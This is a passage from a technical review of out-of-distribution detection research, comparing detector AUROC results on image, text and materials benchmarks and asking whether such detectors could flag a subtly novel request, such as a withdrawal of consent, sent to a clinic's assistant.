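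Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest level of changed meaning to the highest. Softmax's AUROC rose about 5.6 points with each level of changed meaning and fell about 2 points with each level of changed appearance. The AUROC for nearest neighbours rose 6.6 points and fell 2.2. Changed appearance therefore made new objects slightly harder to detect. The paper suggests that an unusual style interferes with the features that carry meaning.

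The results changed with computer-generated images in more extreme styles, such as stained glass and papercut: AUROC for several detectors rose as appearance changed. For Mahalanobis distance, it rose 2.9 points per level of change in appearance and 2.7 per level of change in meaning, while softmax hardly responded to appearance. The photographs in ImageNet-21K contain few drastic changes of style, whereas ImageNet-R consists of them. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, because ordinary variation in style has little effect on the scores, but a drastic change can affect them more than a new object does.

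*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also tested the two shifts separately on large collections. Energy and the largest logit gave consistently good results. Both depend on the size of the features, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. Training the network on example outliers nearly solved the small tests but had trouble on the large ones. The paper attributes much of the success on the small tests to overlap between the training outliers and the test images.

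### Topic and style in text

In text, the detector's formula largely determines which kind of change it responds to. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides the features of a text into semantic features *s*, which help to predict the label, and background features *b*, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature if the task is to tell praise from criticism, and "movie" is a background feature. If the two kinds are independent and the background doesn't depend on the label, then

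*p(y|x)* = *p(b)* · *p(s|y)* · *p(y)* / [*p(b)* · *p(s)*] = *p(s|y)* · *p(y)* / *p(s)*

The background features *b* cancel out of an ideal classifier's class probabilities, so its softmax score should not respond to them. Perplexity estimates *p(x)* = *p(s)* · *p(b)*, which depends on both the semantic features *s* and the background.

The experiments mostly agreed with the algebra. They compared the softmax score of a language classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2, using AUROC:

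| Training texts | New texts | Main change | Softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories of news | 36 other categories | Meaning | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four categories of Wikipedia article | Ten other categories | Meaning | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Sentence pairs from one inference dataset | Sentence pairs from another | Background | 78.7% | 94.6% |

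Perplexity flagged a change of background much more reliably than a change of topic, which fits the false alarms on Swahili conversations. Such an alarm is useful when the change makes the classifier less accurate. The classifier trained on film reviews labelled 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews correctly, so no warning was needed. In the last row, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, so a warning would have helped.

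### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

Using perplexity to detect novelty assumes that familiar inputs are more likely under a model of the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this assumption can fail badly for images. They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact probability density of an image, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. Glow then gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images.

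The researchers measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image contains 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 2³³⁰⁰ in density. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, with 1.833 bits compared with 2.958 for clothing. The effect also appeared in two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

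Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference partly by the variance of the two sets of images. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each image has 1,000 independent values with a mean of 0, and that the standard deviation is 1 in the training set and 0.5 in the foreign set. A Gaussian model fitted to the training set gives each image a log density equal to a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum averages 1,000 for training images and 250 for foreign ones, so the log density of the foreign images is 375 higher on average. If the sets swap roles, the model divides each square by the new training variance, 0.25. Half the sum then averages 500 for training images and 2,000 for foreign ones, so the foreign images score 1,500 lower on average, as one would expect.

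The first model's density is highest where all 1,000 values are 0, yet almost no training image is near that point. Researchers have therefore proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) note that this approach also misses some cases. They also cite evidence that models such as Glow learn the relations between neighbouring pixels more than the content of an image.

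Viviers and colleagues used this tendency on purpose to find camera faults and other changes in image quality, a task for which a detector should be sensitive to appearance. Their method separates each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes, then estimates how likely the detail is given the blurred version. They report that it detects corrupted images accurately.

### Recent disagreements and exceptions

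Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag changed appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) counts restyled images of known classes as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. It adds that far-distribution images are easier to detect because their style is different. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts because a network may be unreliable on them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise treats ImageNet-R as something to detect. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead uses a full-spectrum test, in which the detector should accept images with a changed appearance. The same behaviour could therefore improve a detector's result in one paper and count as an error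 in another.

Current detectors still do poorly when conditions change. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) considers a stream of images in which familiar and foreign objects undergo the same change, such as a turn in the weather. Detectors that rely on information about the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 50%. The paper's own method partly avoids this problem by continually updating its estimate of which direction in the features separates familiar from foreign images. It needs no labels or access to the training data, but it does need batches that contain both kinds of image under the same conditions. A single withdrawal of consent among thousands of routine requests would probably be too little data for such a method.

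*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that looking for semantic shift in the features or logits of an ordinary classifier is often not a sensible aim, and that *p(x)* is not a substitute for the probability that *x* came from a different distribution. Bayes' rule shows why:

*p*(OOD|*x*) = *p*(*x*|OOD) · *p*(OOD) / *p*(*x*)

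where *p(x)* now covers every input that the system receives, ordinary and OOD together. The answer depends on how common *x* is among the new inputs, and training data alone can't supply that. Two requests may be equally rare in the clinic's validation data, though one is a harmless oddity and the other is typical of requests made after consent has ended.

Jaziri and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a single score doesn't identify the kind of change, also prove that when inputs with the same score vary enough, there are distributions that differ from the training distribution and from each other but produce exactly the same scores. A detector flags inputs from these distributions at its false positive rate, so one set to flag 1% of ordinary inputs would catch only 1% of the new ones. The proof doesn't show that morally novel cases belong to such a distribution.

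### Where morally relevant novelty fits

The evidence so far concerns objects in images and the topics and styles of texts. None of these experiments tested whether a score responds to a change in what ought to be done, so extending the results to moral cases is an inference. The standard definitions are also hard to apply to such a change.

*OODBench* (2026) applies the usual definition of semantic shift to vision-language models, which requires that the training and test data share no labels. A system that judges conduct may have only two labels, "permissible" and "impermissible", and its developers will normally have included examples of both. A kind of wrong that they didn't foresee still belongs under "impermissible", so it isn't a new class.

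Variant B came close to being a semantic shift only because the clinic's validation data contained no refusals. If the developers added 50 requests from strangers, which the assistant should refuse, both answers would occur in the data and Variant B would no longer come close. The data would still contain no example of someone withdrawing consent. As with the cat and the classifier of dogs and vehicles, whether a case counts as a semantic shift depends on how someone chose the labels.

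Variant B doesn't look like a covariate shift either, because it looks almost the same as a routine request but calls for the opposite answer. It still meets the literal formula, which only requires *p(x)* to change while *p(y|x)* stays fixed. The mix of requests changed, but the clinic's rule didn't, because a withdrawal of consent would always have ruled out sending the records. Once the data include refusals, a full-spectrum test that followed this reasoning would count Variant B as in-distribution and penalise a detector for flagging it.

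*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses the term "semantic shift" for what Hodge, Paterson and Habli call concept shift, in which the correct answer changes but the inputs don't. This definition doesn't fit the full text of Variant B, because the extra clause changes the input. But it may fit the features *z* from which a detector computes its score. If the clause barely affects *z*, the routine request and Variant B have nearly the same *z*, even though the correct answer is "send" for the routine request and "do not send" for Variant B.

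The division between semantic and background features is equally awkward, because it puts consent in the background even though consent decides what the clinic should do. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* defines a background feature as one that doesn't depend on the label. Consent was on file in every validated request, so it could not have helped to predict the answer. This remained true after the developers added the strangers' requests, provided that consent was on file for those too. Nothing in these requests would train a classifier to use consent. Perplexity does take the background into account, but in the experiments above the background differed throughout the text, while in Variant B it differs in one clause.

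Finer labels could make Variant B a semantic shift under the standard definitions. If the classes were reasons, such as "consent on file" and "requested by a stranger", then "consent withdrawn" would be a new class. A detector might then have some chance of catching it, since softmax still reached 79.8% on new classes in ImageNet-OOD that looked similar to the training photographs. But the developers would have to know which reasons matter and label their data accordingly. The comparison with ImageNet-OOD also favors the detector, because a photograph there gets its label from the new object, such as a fried egg, whereas the withdrawal of consent is one clause in an otherwise ordinary request.

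## How well do the detectors work when new inputs closely resemble old ones?

Detectors generally do worse on new inputs that resemble the training data than on inputs that don't. How much worse depends on the network, the detector and how researchers define resemblance. Variant B, the clinic's usual request with a withdrawal of consent, closely resembles a routine request, so the most relevant tests in the standard literature are those on near-distribution inputs. Those tests use photographs, documents, texts and materials, so their results apply to the clinic only by inference.

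### Other photographs and house numbers

The most familiar test uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two image collections that are similar in style but have no classes in common. When a network is trained on one, a detector should flag images from the other as new. Photographs of house numbers, which differ much more from the training images, are used for comparison. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that the best published AUROC at the time for a network trained on CIFAR-100 was close to 99% for house numbers but only about 85% for CIFAR-10.

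*Decodable but Not Detectable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Balachandran (2026), includes the same comparison for two kinds of network. ResNet-50 is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its features from small patches of the image, while a vision transformer relates all parts of the image to each other. Both learned from ImageNet photographs before further training on a CIFAR collection. The table gives the AUROC for nearest neighbours.

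| Network | Trained on | Other CIFAR collection | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 92.8% |

House numbers are easier to detect in every row, but the difference ranges from about 3 percentage points to 19. Detection also depends on which collection is familiar. ResNet-50 does well when CIFAR-100 is new and badly when CIFAR-10 is new, although the two collections are equally similar in both cases. Balachandran attributes this to the narrow classes of CIFAR-100, which already cover much of what the broad classes of CIFAR-10 show.

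Even CIFAR-100 isn't especially close to CIFAR-10. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes images made specifically to be near CIFAR-10 and reports that they were far harder to detect than house numbers or CIFAR-100 images, both with softmax-based scores and with Mahalanobis distance.

### Larger tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under the same conditions, so their results are easier to compare than those in the papers that introduced each detector. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. The far sets showed handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

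For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the near sets were SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21K categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets were textures and two collections of photographs from other sources. The ImageNet-200 test uses the same new images with a network trained on only 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The table gives the average AUROC for each group.

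| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
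| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, nearest neighbours performs best of the five detectors on the far sets, but softmax, energy and relative Mahalanobis distance all beat it on the near sets. A detector chosen for its far results would therefore be a poor choice for near inputs. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance is only slightly better than chance on the near sets, and the relative version scores more than 21 points higher.

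A detector with an AUROC of 76% could raise very few correct alarms. If the scores of ordinary and new inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 76% catches about 9% of the new inputs. One with an AUROC of 90% catches about 30%, and one with 96% catches about 56%. In an office with 10,000 ordinary requests and 20 new ones a month, the 76% detector would catch about two of the new requests and raise 100 false alarms. Real scores don't follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows how much a gap of 10 or 15 points can matter.

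The pattern in the table has one exception. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, softmax did slightly better on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%), and so did energy (80.9% and 79.8%). Mahalanobis distance again did worse on the near sets (58.7%) than on the far ones (69.4%).

The ImageNet results also need some care, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets into near and far by how well the detectors performed on them. This guaranteed lower scores for the near sets. They sorted the CIFAR test sets by what the images showed, but this was hard to do for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied. On CIFAR-10, where the problem doesn't arise, the gap between near and far is only 2 to 6 points. The large gaps on ImageNet show that detectors struggle with some sets of new objects, but not how much of the difficulty comes from resemblance.

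Progress has been slower on the near sets too. On ImageNet-1K, ASH, of which ASH-B is a variant, raised the far result from softmax's 85.2% to 95.7%, but the near result only from 76.0% to 78.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets. The best near result, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on altered copies of its images.

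In these near results, only ordinary ImageNet photographs count as familiar. When corrupted and restyled images of known classes also counted as familiar, softmax's AUROC on near inputs for ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. An operator whose ordinary inputs vary in appearance should therefore expect worse performance than the table shows.

Two years later, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) still write in *BootOOD* that detectors added to an already trained network often plateau in performance when new classes resemble known ones.

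### Large pretrained networks

Fort and colleagues provide the best evidence that near-distribution inputs need not be so hard to detect. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and used standard scores to detect CIFAR-10 images. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96.2% and softmax 92.1%, compared with the previous best of 85%. On DNA sequences, a transformer pretrained without labels raised the best AUROC from 66% to 77%.

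The researchers also tried the CIFAR task themselves, sorting photographs by whether they belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. They don't claim that this is the best a person could do, but the result suggests that some of the remaining errors come from photographs that are hard for anyone to classify.

The network's pretraining and design both seem to have contributed. Two convolutional networks pretrained on the same ImageNet-21K photographs reached only 81.7% and 90.1% with Mahalanobis distance. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues found no noticeable advantage for transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, so a transformer without broader pretraining may not help. They also tested two models pretrained on much larger collections. CLIP was much better on far sets but gave mixed results on near ones. DINOv2, which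 is trained on images without labels, did better than the ordinary network on both.

In one illustration, Fort and colleagues compare how networks represent sunflowers and turtles, which are classes in CIFAR-100, and automobiles, which are not. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 mixed the automobiles in with the familiar classes. A network that was only pretrained separated the three groups, but the Mahalanobis scores still didn't mark the automobiles as unusual. The scores did so only after the pretrained network was trained further on CIFAR-100. In this example, detection required both the broad set of features learned in pretraining and training to tell the familiar classes apart.

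However, ImageNet-21K contains many photographs of cars, dogs and aeroplanes, so the CIFAR-10 classes were new to the task but probably not to the network. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a network can often flag a kind of object that appeared in its pretraining data but doesn't belong to the current task. That ability would still be useful in many settings, including the clinic.

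Knowing something about the new classes helped even more. One labelled image from each new class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. CLIP reached 94.8% using only the names of the new classes. But these methods require someone to know in advance what the new classes will be, and the clinic's developers did not anticipate theirs.

### A new topic and a neighbouring topic

Pretrained models also do well on text when the topic or task changes. Balachandran used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative. Mahalanobis distance detected newsgroup posts with an AUROC of 92.7%, news articles with 94.0% and sentence pairs from an inference test with 89.8%. These texts differ from film reviews throughout, in subject and usually in style.

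The detectors did much worse when the new texts came from a neighbouring topic. In another experiment, RoBERTa learned to classify newsgroup posts without seeing any from a group about Macintosh hardware. The AUROC for detecting those posts was 51.4% with Mahalanobis distance and 57.1% with nearest neighbours. This was the hardest of the paper's 19 tests with no known flaw, so it isn't typical. Still, it shows that a detector that reliably catches a large change of topic can be nearly useless for a small one.

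RoBERTa's features still held some information that distinguished the Macintosh posts from the familiar ones. Balachandran trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both groups, using measurements of how the features responded when parts of the model were switched off, and it separated them with an AUROC of 88.2%. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which a classifier that has seen the new class can recognise it but a detector that has seen only familiar data can't. The clinic's detector would have the same limitation, since it has only the validation requests to go on.

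### Errors in the tests

Low near-distribution results can also come from a badly built test. Balachandran found one while testing a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the supposed new class. The AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but this was scored as failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

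Other near results may have the same cause. To check, Balachandran looked for cases in which a classifier with labelled examples could separate the two groups almost perfectly while the best ordinary detector stayed below 65%. This rule found 18 of 20 deliberately introduced flaws and wrongly flagged one of 32 sound tests. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image collections, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 trained on the first and tested on the second. Balachandran considers this a false alarm because the pair was put together correctly and is simply hard. The usual image tests therefore don't seem to contain this error, although the check did not cover the large ImageNet near sets.

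Test sets can also contain the opposite error, where supposedly new images show familiar objects. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half of the images in some widely used sets showed objects from known classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO test set by hand to avoid this problem.

Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions because of how they measure nearness. Balachandran reported that a classifier given labelled examples outperformed ordinary detectors by a wider margin when new inputs were closer to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79 between margin and distance. But the measure of distance was itself a detector's score. Balachandran withdrew the claim after an independent measure gave a correlation of only −0.035. A similar objection applies to OpenOOD v1.5,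 which also uses detectors' results to decide which ImageNet sets count as near.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) avoids this circularity by measuring distance with CLIP and sorting test sets into near, middle and far groups. But its near group is near only compared with the other two, because all the test sets it lists show scenes, textures or house numbers, which Zhang and colleagues count as far from CIFAR.

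Within those groups, the best detector depended on both the distance of the new inputs and the network. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, detectors based on energy or the largest logit were consistently among the best on near sets, while those based on the geometry of the features did better on farther ones. For pretrained vision transformers, no single type of detector led on the near sets. An operator therefore can't simply adopt the winner of a published comparison, especially as nobody knows in advance how far away the next new input will be. The study ranks detectors on a different measure from AUROC, so its figures can't be compared with those above.

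Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose using the arrangement of the training data in the network's features to shortlist detectors, without any new inputs. In a trial on a different convolutional network, the best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best available detector than any single fixed choice did. The improvement was smallest on the near sets. The method did not transfer well to vision transformers or to networks trained on ImageNet.

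### Differences that disappear from the features

Some new inputs differ clearly from the training data but resemble it in the features a detector uses. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index or stiffness. They divided materials by chemical composition or crystal structure, trained each network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as new. For instance, an oxide might be new to a network trained only on other compounds.

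Across 264 combinations of property, network and division, each of the 15 detectors had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. The best, which measures the angle between the features of a new material and those of its nearest training example, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled examples of the familiar and new materials. The classifiers could sometimes separate the two groups well for two of the five properties, refractive index and resistance to shearing, so the features contained information that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, the classifiers did no better than chance either.

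The researchers suggest that a network keeps the information its task requires. Refractive index depends strongly on a material's composition, so a network that predicts it would tend to retain details of composition. Resistance to compression, one of the other three properties, can be predicted from coarser facts such as density and the stiffness of the bonds. On these three properties, the classifiers stayed close to chance even when the familiar and new materials differed substantially in composition, because the network had discarded that information from the input.

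Yu and colleagues did not sort the materials by how closely they resembled each other, so this is not a direct test of nearness. Their networks also predict quantities, while most detectors were developed for classifiers. Not every missed material was a problem, since in 111 of the 264 combinations the network's predictions were no worse on the new materials than on the familiar ones. When predictions did get worse, the detectors tended to do better as the errors grew. For the clinic, the result suggests that the assistant's features could omit a withdrawal of consent if its training never required it to take account of consent. A study of materials can't establish whether that happens in a language model.

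### Resemblance between objects and between moral cases

Near-distribution photographs may be easier or harder to detect than Variant B. As in the comparison with ImageNet-OOD, Variant B is probably harder to detect, because only one clause of it is new. But some CIFAR photographs are difficult even for people, whereas any clerk who read the clause would know not to send the records.

Pretraining might help the clinic as it helped Fort and colleagues, because a language model's training data almost certainly includes text about people withdrawing consent. But in the automobile example, the scores became useful only after the network was trained to tell the familiar classes apart, and none of the clinic's validation requests would train a model to distinguish valid consent from withdrawn consent.

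None of these studies used new inputs that were chosen because they called for a different action. The studies tested similar classes of object, and that similarity is only analogous to similarity between moral cases. An AUROC of 76% on SSB-hard and NINCO, or 96% on CIFAR-10, is therefore not an estimate of how reliably a detector would flag a withdrawal of consent.

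## Why are inputs close to the training data the hardest to flag?

An input that closely resembles the training data differs from it in only a few respects, and the standard scores are bad at detecting these differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that detectors built on a classifier answer the wrong question, and the extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, gives three reasons. The classifier may not have learned any feature that shows the difference. If it has, a distance score mixes that feature with many irrelevant ones. And a classifier can assign high confidence to the best-fitting label even when none of its labels fits. The evidence comes from photographs and sentence pairs, so applying it to the clinic's requests is an inference.

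### Features that the training labels do not require

Training rewards a classifier only for computing features that tell its classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats in a plot of the network's features, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. To separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, the network presumably needed little more than signs of a furry animal, which dogs also have.

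The researchers also estimated how well the features of larger networks can distinguish new images from familiar ones. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three collections of new images: ImageNet-OOD, textures and nature photographs. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both the familiar and the new images. A real detector never gets such labels. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no detector using the same features can remove. Scores computed from the outputs have the same limit, because the network computes its outputs from its features.

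The oracle only approximates this limit. It is a linear classifier, which divides the features with a single flat boundary, so it would miss new inputs that surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, even though a distance score would catch them. In practice, the oracle's labelled examples gave it a large advantage. It consistently outperformed the best of six ordinary detectors when Li and colleagues compared them on ImageNet-OOD.

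Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation of why a network discards such information. They divide an input into two independent parts. One part, *x_y*, varies in the training data and predicts the label there. The other, *x_d*, is the same throughout, such as the fact that every image is an X-ray. The correct label may depend on both parts, but a network can get every training example right from *x_y* alone. The researchers assume that training minimises

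*L* = *I(x; z)* − *β* · *I(z; y)*

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises features *z* for carrying information about the input, and the second rewards them for carrying information about the label. Keeping *x_d* increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so at the minimum *I(x_d; z)* = 0 and the features reveal nothing about *x_d*. As an example, the paper suggests that a network might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the fact that he is purple.

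Real networks don't compress their inputs this thoroughly, so the proof describes an ideal case, but the experimental results are consistent with it. After a network was trained further on images of bowel tissue, a detector using its softmax score missed 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of textures. A person can easily tell a handwritten digit from bowel tissue, but the network had only learned to tell kinds of tissue apart. A nearest-neighbour detector missed none of the digits or textures when it used features from the pretrained network DINOv2, without any training on tissue.

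In the clinic, consent corresponds to *x_d* because the correct answer depended on it, but it never varied in the validated requests. A network trained from scratch on those requests might therefore not represent consent at all, though a pretrained language model would probably retain some information about the clause.

### A few informative features among many

Even if the features contain the relevant difference, a distance score doesn't isolate it. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the features of familiar and new images together. They kept only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap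 to the oracle.

This procedure works as a diagnosis but not as a detector, because it needed the new images both to find the directions and to decide how many to keep. The best directions also differed between image collections. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount irrelevant directions using only training data, but it gave little or no improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformers.

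Balachandran proves a related result for familiar and new inputs that follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix *C*. If their means differ by *Δ*, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on *Δ* only through the length

√(*Δ*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *Δ*)

Standard detectors score an input by how far its features shift from the training data, relative to the features' ordinary spread. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the score, so an input in which someone withdraws consent gets the same score as one with an unusually formal greeting if the two shifts are the same size by this measure.

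An invented calculation for the clinic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a detector uses 100 features, which vary independently among ordinary requests and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its score is the squared distance from the mean:

*s(x)* = *z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*₁₀₀²

For ordinary requests, the score averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14.1. A threshold of 124.3 gives a false positive rate of 5%.

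Variant B, the usual request plus a withdrawal of consent, moves one feature by 3 standard deviations. This raises the average score by 3² = 9 to 109, with a standard deviation of 15.4. The threshold is about one standard deviation above that average, so the detector flags Variant B about 16% of the time. Variant A, the harmless request in an unfamiliar language, moves 50 features by 1 standard deviation each. This raises the average score by 50 to 150, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below that average, so the detector flags Variant A about 90% of the time.

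A test on the consent feature alone would do much better. Flagging any request more than 1.96 standard deviations from that feature's mean would also give a 5% false positive rate, and it would catch about 85% of Variant B requests. The test's AUROC for Variant B would be about 97%, compared with 67% for the full distance. At a 1% false positive rate, it would still catch about 66% of these requests, while the full distance would catch about 5%.

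Variant B is the same in both tests. The other 99 features only add random variation, which hides the one shift that matters. The next table shows how the detection rate falls as the number of features increases, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%.

| Features in the score | Share of Variant B requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% |

Real features are correlated and don't follow perfect bell curves, and nobody has measured how far a withdrawal of consent moves them. The figures for Variant A also depend on the assumption that a new language shifts many features at once, which is consistent with the false alarms on Swahili that Feng and colleagues found.

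The detector does worse if the network never learned a consent feature, because the clause then changes none of the 100 features and requests like Variant B get the same range of scores as routine ones. It flags 5% of them, the same as its false positive rate on routine requests, and the AUROC is 50%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag routine requests at the same higher rate. A different scoring formula wouldn't help either, because the scores in this example depend only on the features. The clinic would need to change the features or check consent another way.

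### Confidence about a label

Detectors based on softmax and energy scores flag inputs on which a classifier seems unsure. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the familiar population. A classifier's outputs measure uncertainty about the label, and these detectors use it as a substitute for uncertainty about the population.

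In a simple demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks. The distribution of its confidence was nearly the same for dogs as for trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them. This happened because the network had learned only one distinction, and the dogs fell well to one side of it. An input can therefore be close to the training data in a network's features even if it looks very different to a person, although inputs that look similar to the training data are more likely to be close.

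A classifier can also be unsure about a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, and more than one label may be right. Classifiers were less confident on these photographs than on other familiar ones, and confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. An operator relying on these scores would get false alarms from ordinary, cluttered photographs and miss confident mistakes.

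Both errors also occur in larger networks. The softmax score had an average miss rate of 66.5% across 14 popular image networks and the same three collections of new images.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar kinds of text, but its softmax score failed to flag 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 82.6% of pairs adapted from a question-answering test. The caption pairs pose the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged many of them correctly, which makes the 95.6% figure less worrying than it looks. The question-answering pairs come from a different task, so they are better evidence that a model can be confident when its labels don't apply.

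The classifier's confidence about Variant B might even be justified. If the clinic's classifier sorts requests by type of record, it could correctly and confidently label Variant B as a request for blood test results. If the labels are "send" and "refuse", and every refused request in the training data came from a stranger, the classifier would probably label Variant B "send" with high confidence, because it comes from the usual relative and looks like all the other requests with that label.

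### When resemblance makes detection easier

Detection does not always become harder as new inputs become more like the training data, although these causes suggest it should. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images with small foreign marks. Most detectors caught a mark more easily when its colour was similar to that of the region the network needed for its task. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later studies found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

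In the main tests, networks learned to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign from photographs without ink marks or colour charts. The detectors then had to flag photographs that contained either. Lesions are mostly reddish brown, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This comparison is weak on its own because only 22 photographs had red ink alone, according to the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Many more photographs had colour charts. The researchers also recoloured the charts digitally to check whether something else about the photographs explained the results, and most detectors still did worse on charts with colours unlike the lesions.

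An experiment on chest X-rays gives clearer evidence that the features a network has learned affect which foreign marks a detector finds. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, then added small squares of varying brightness to test images. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares.

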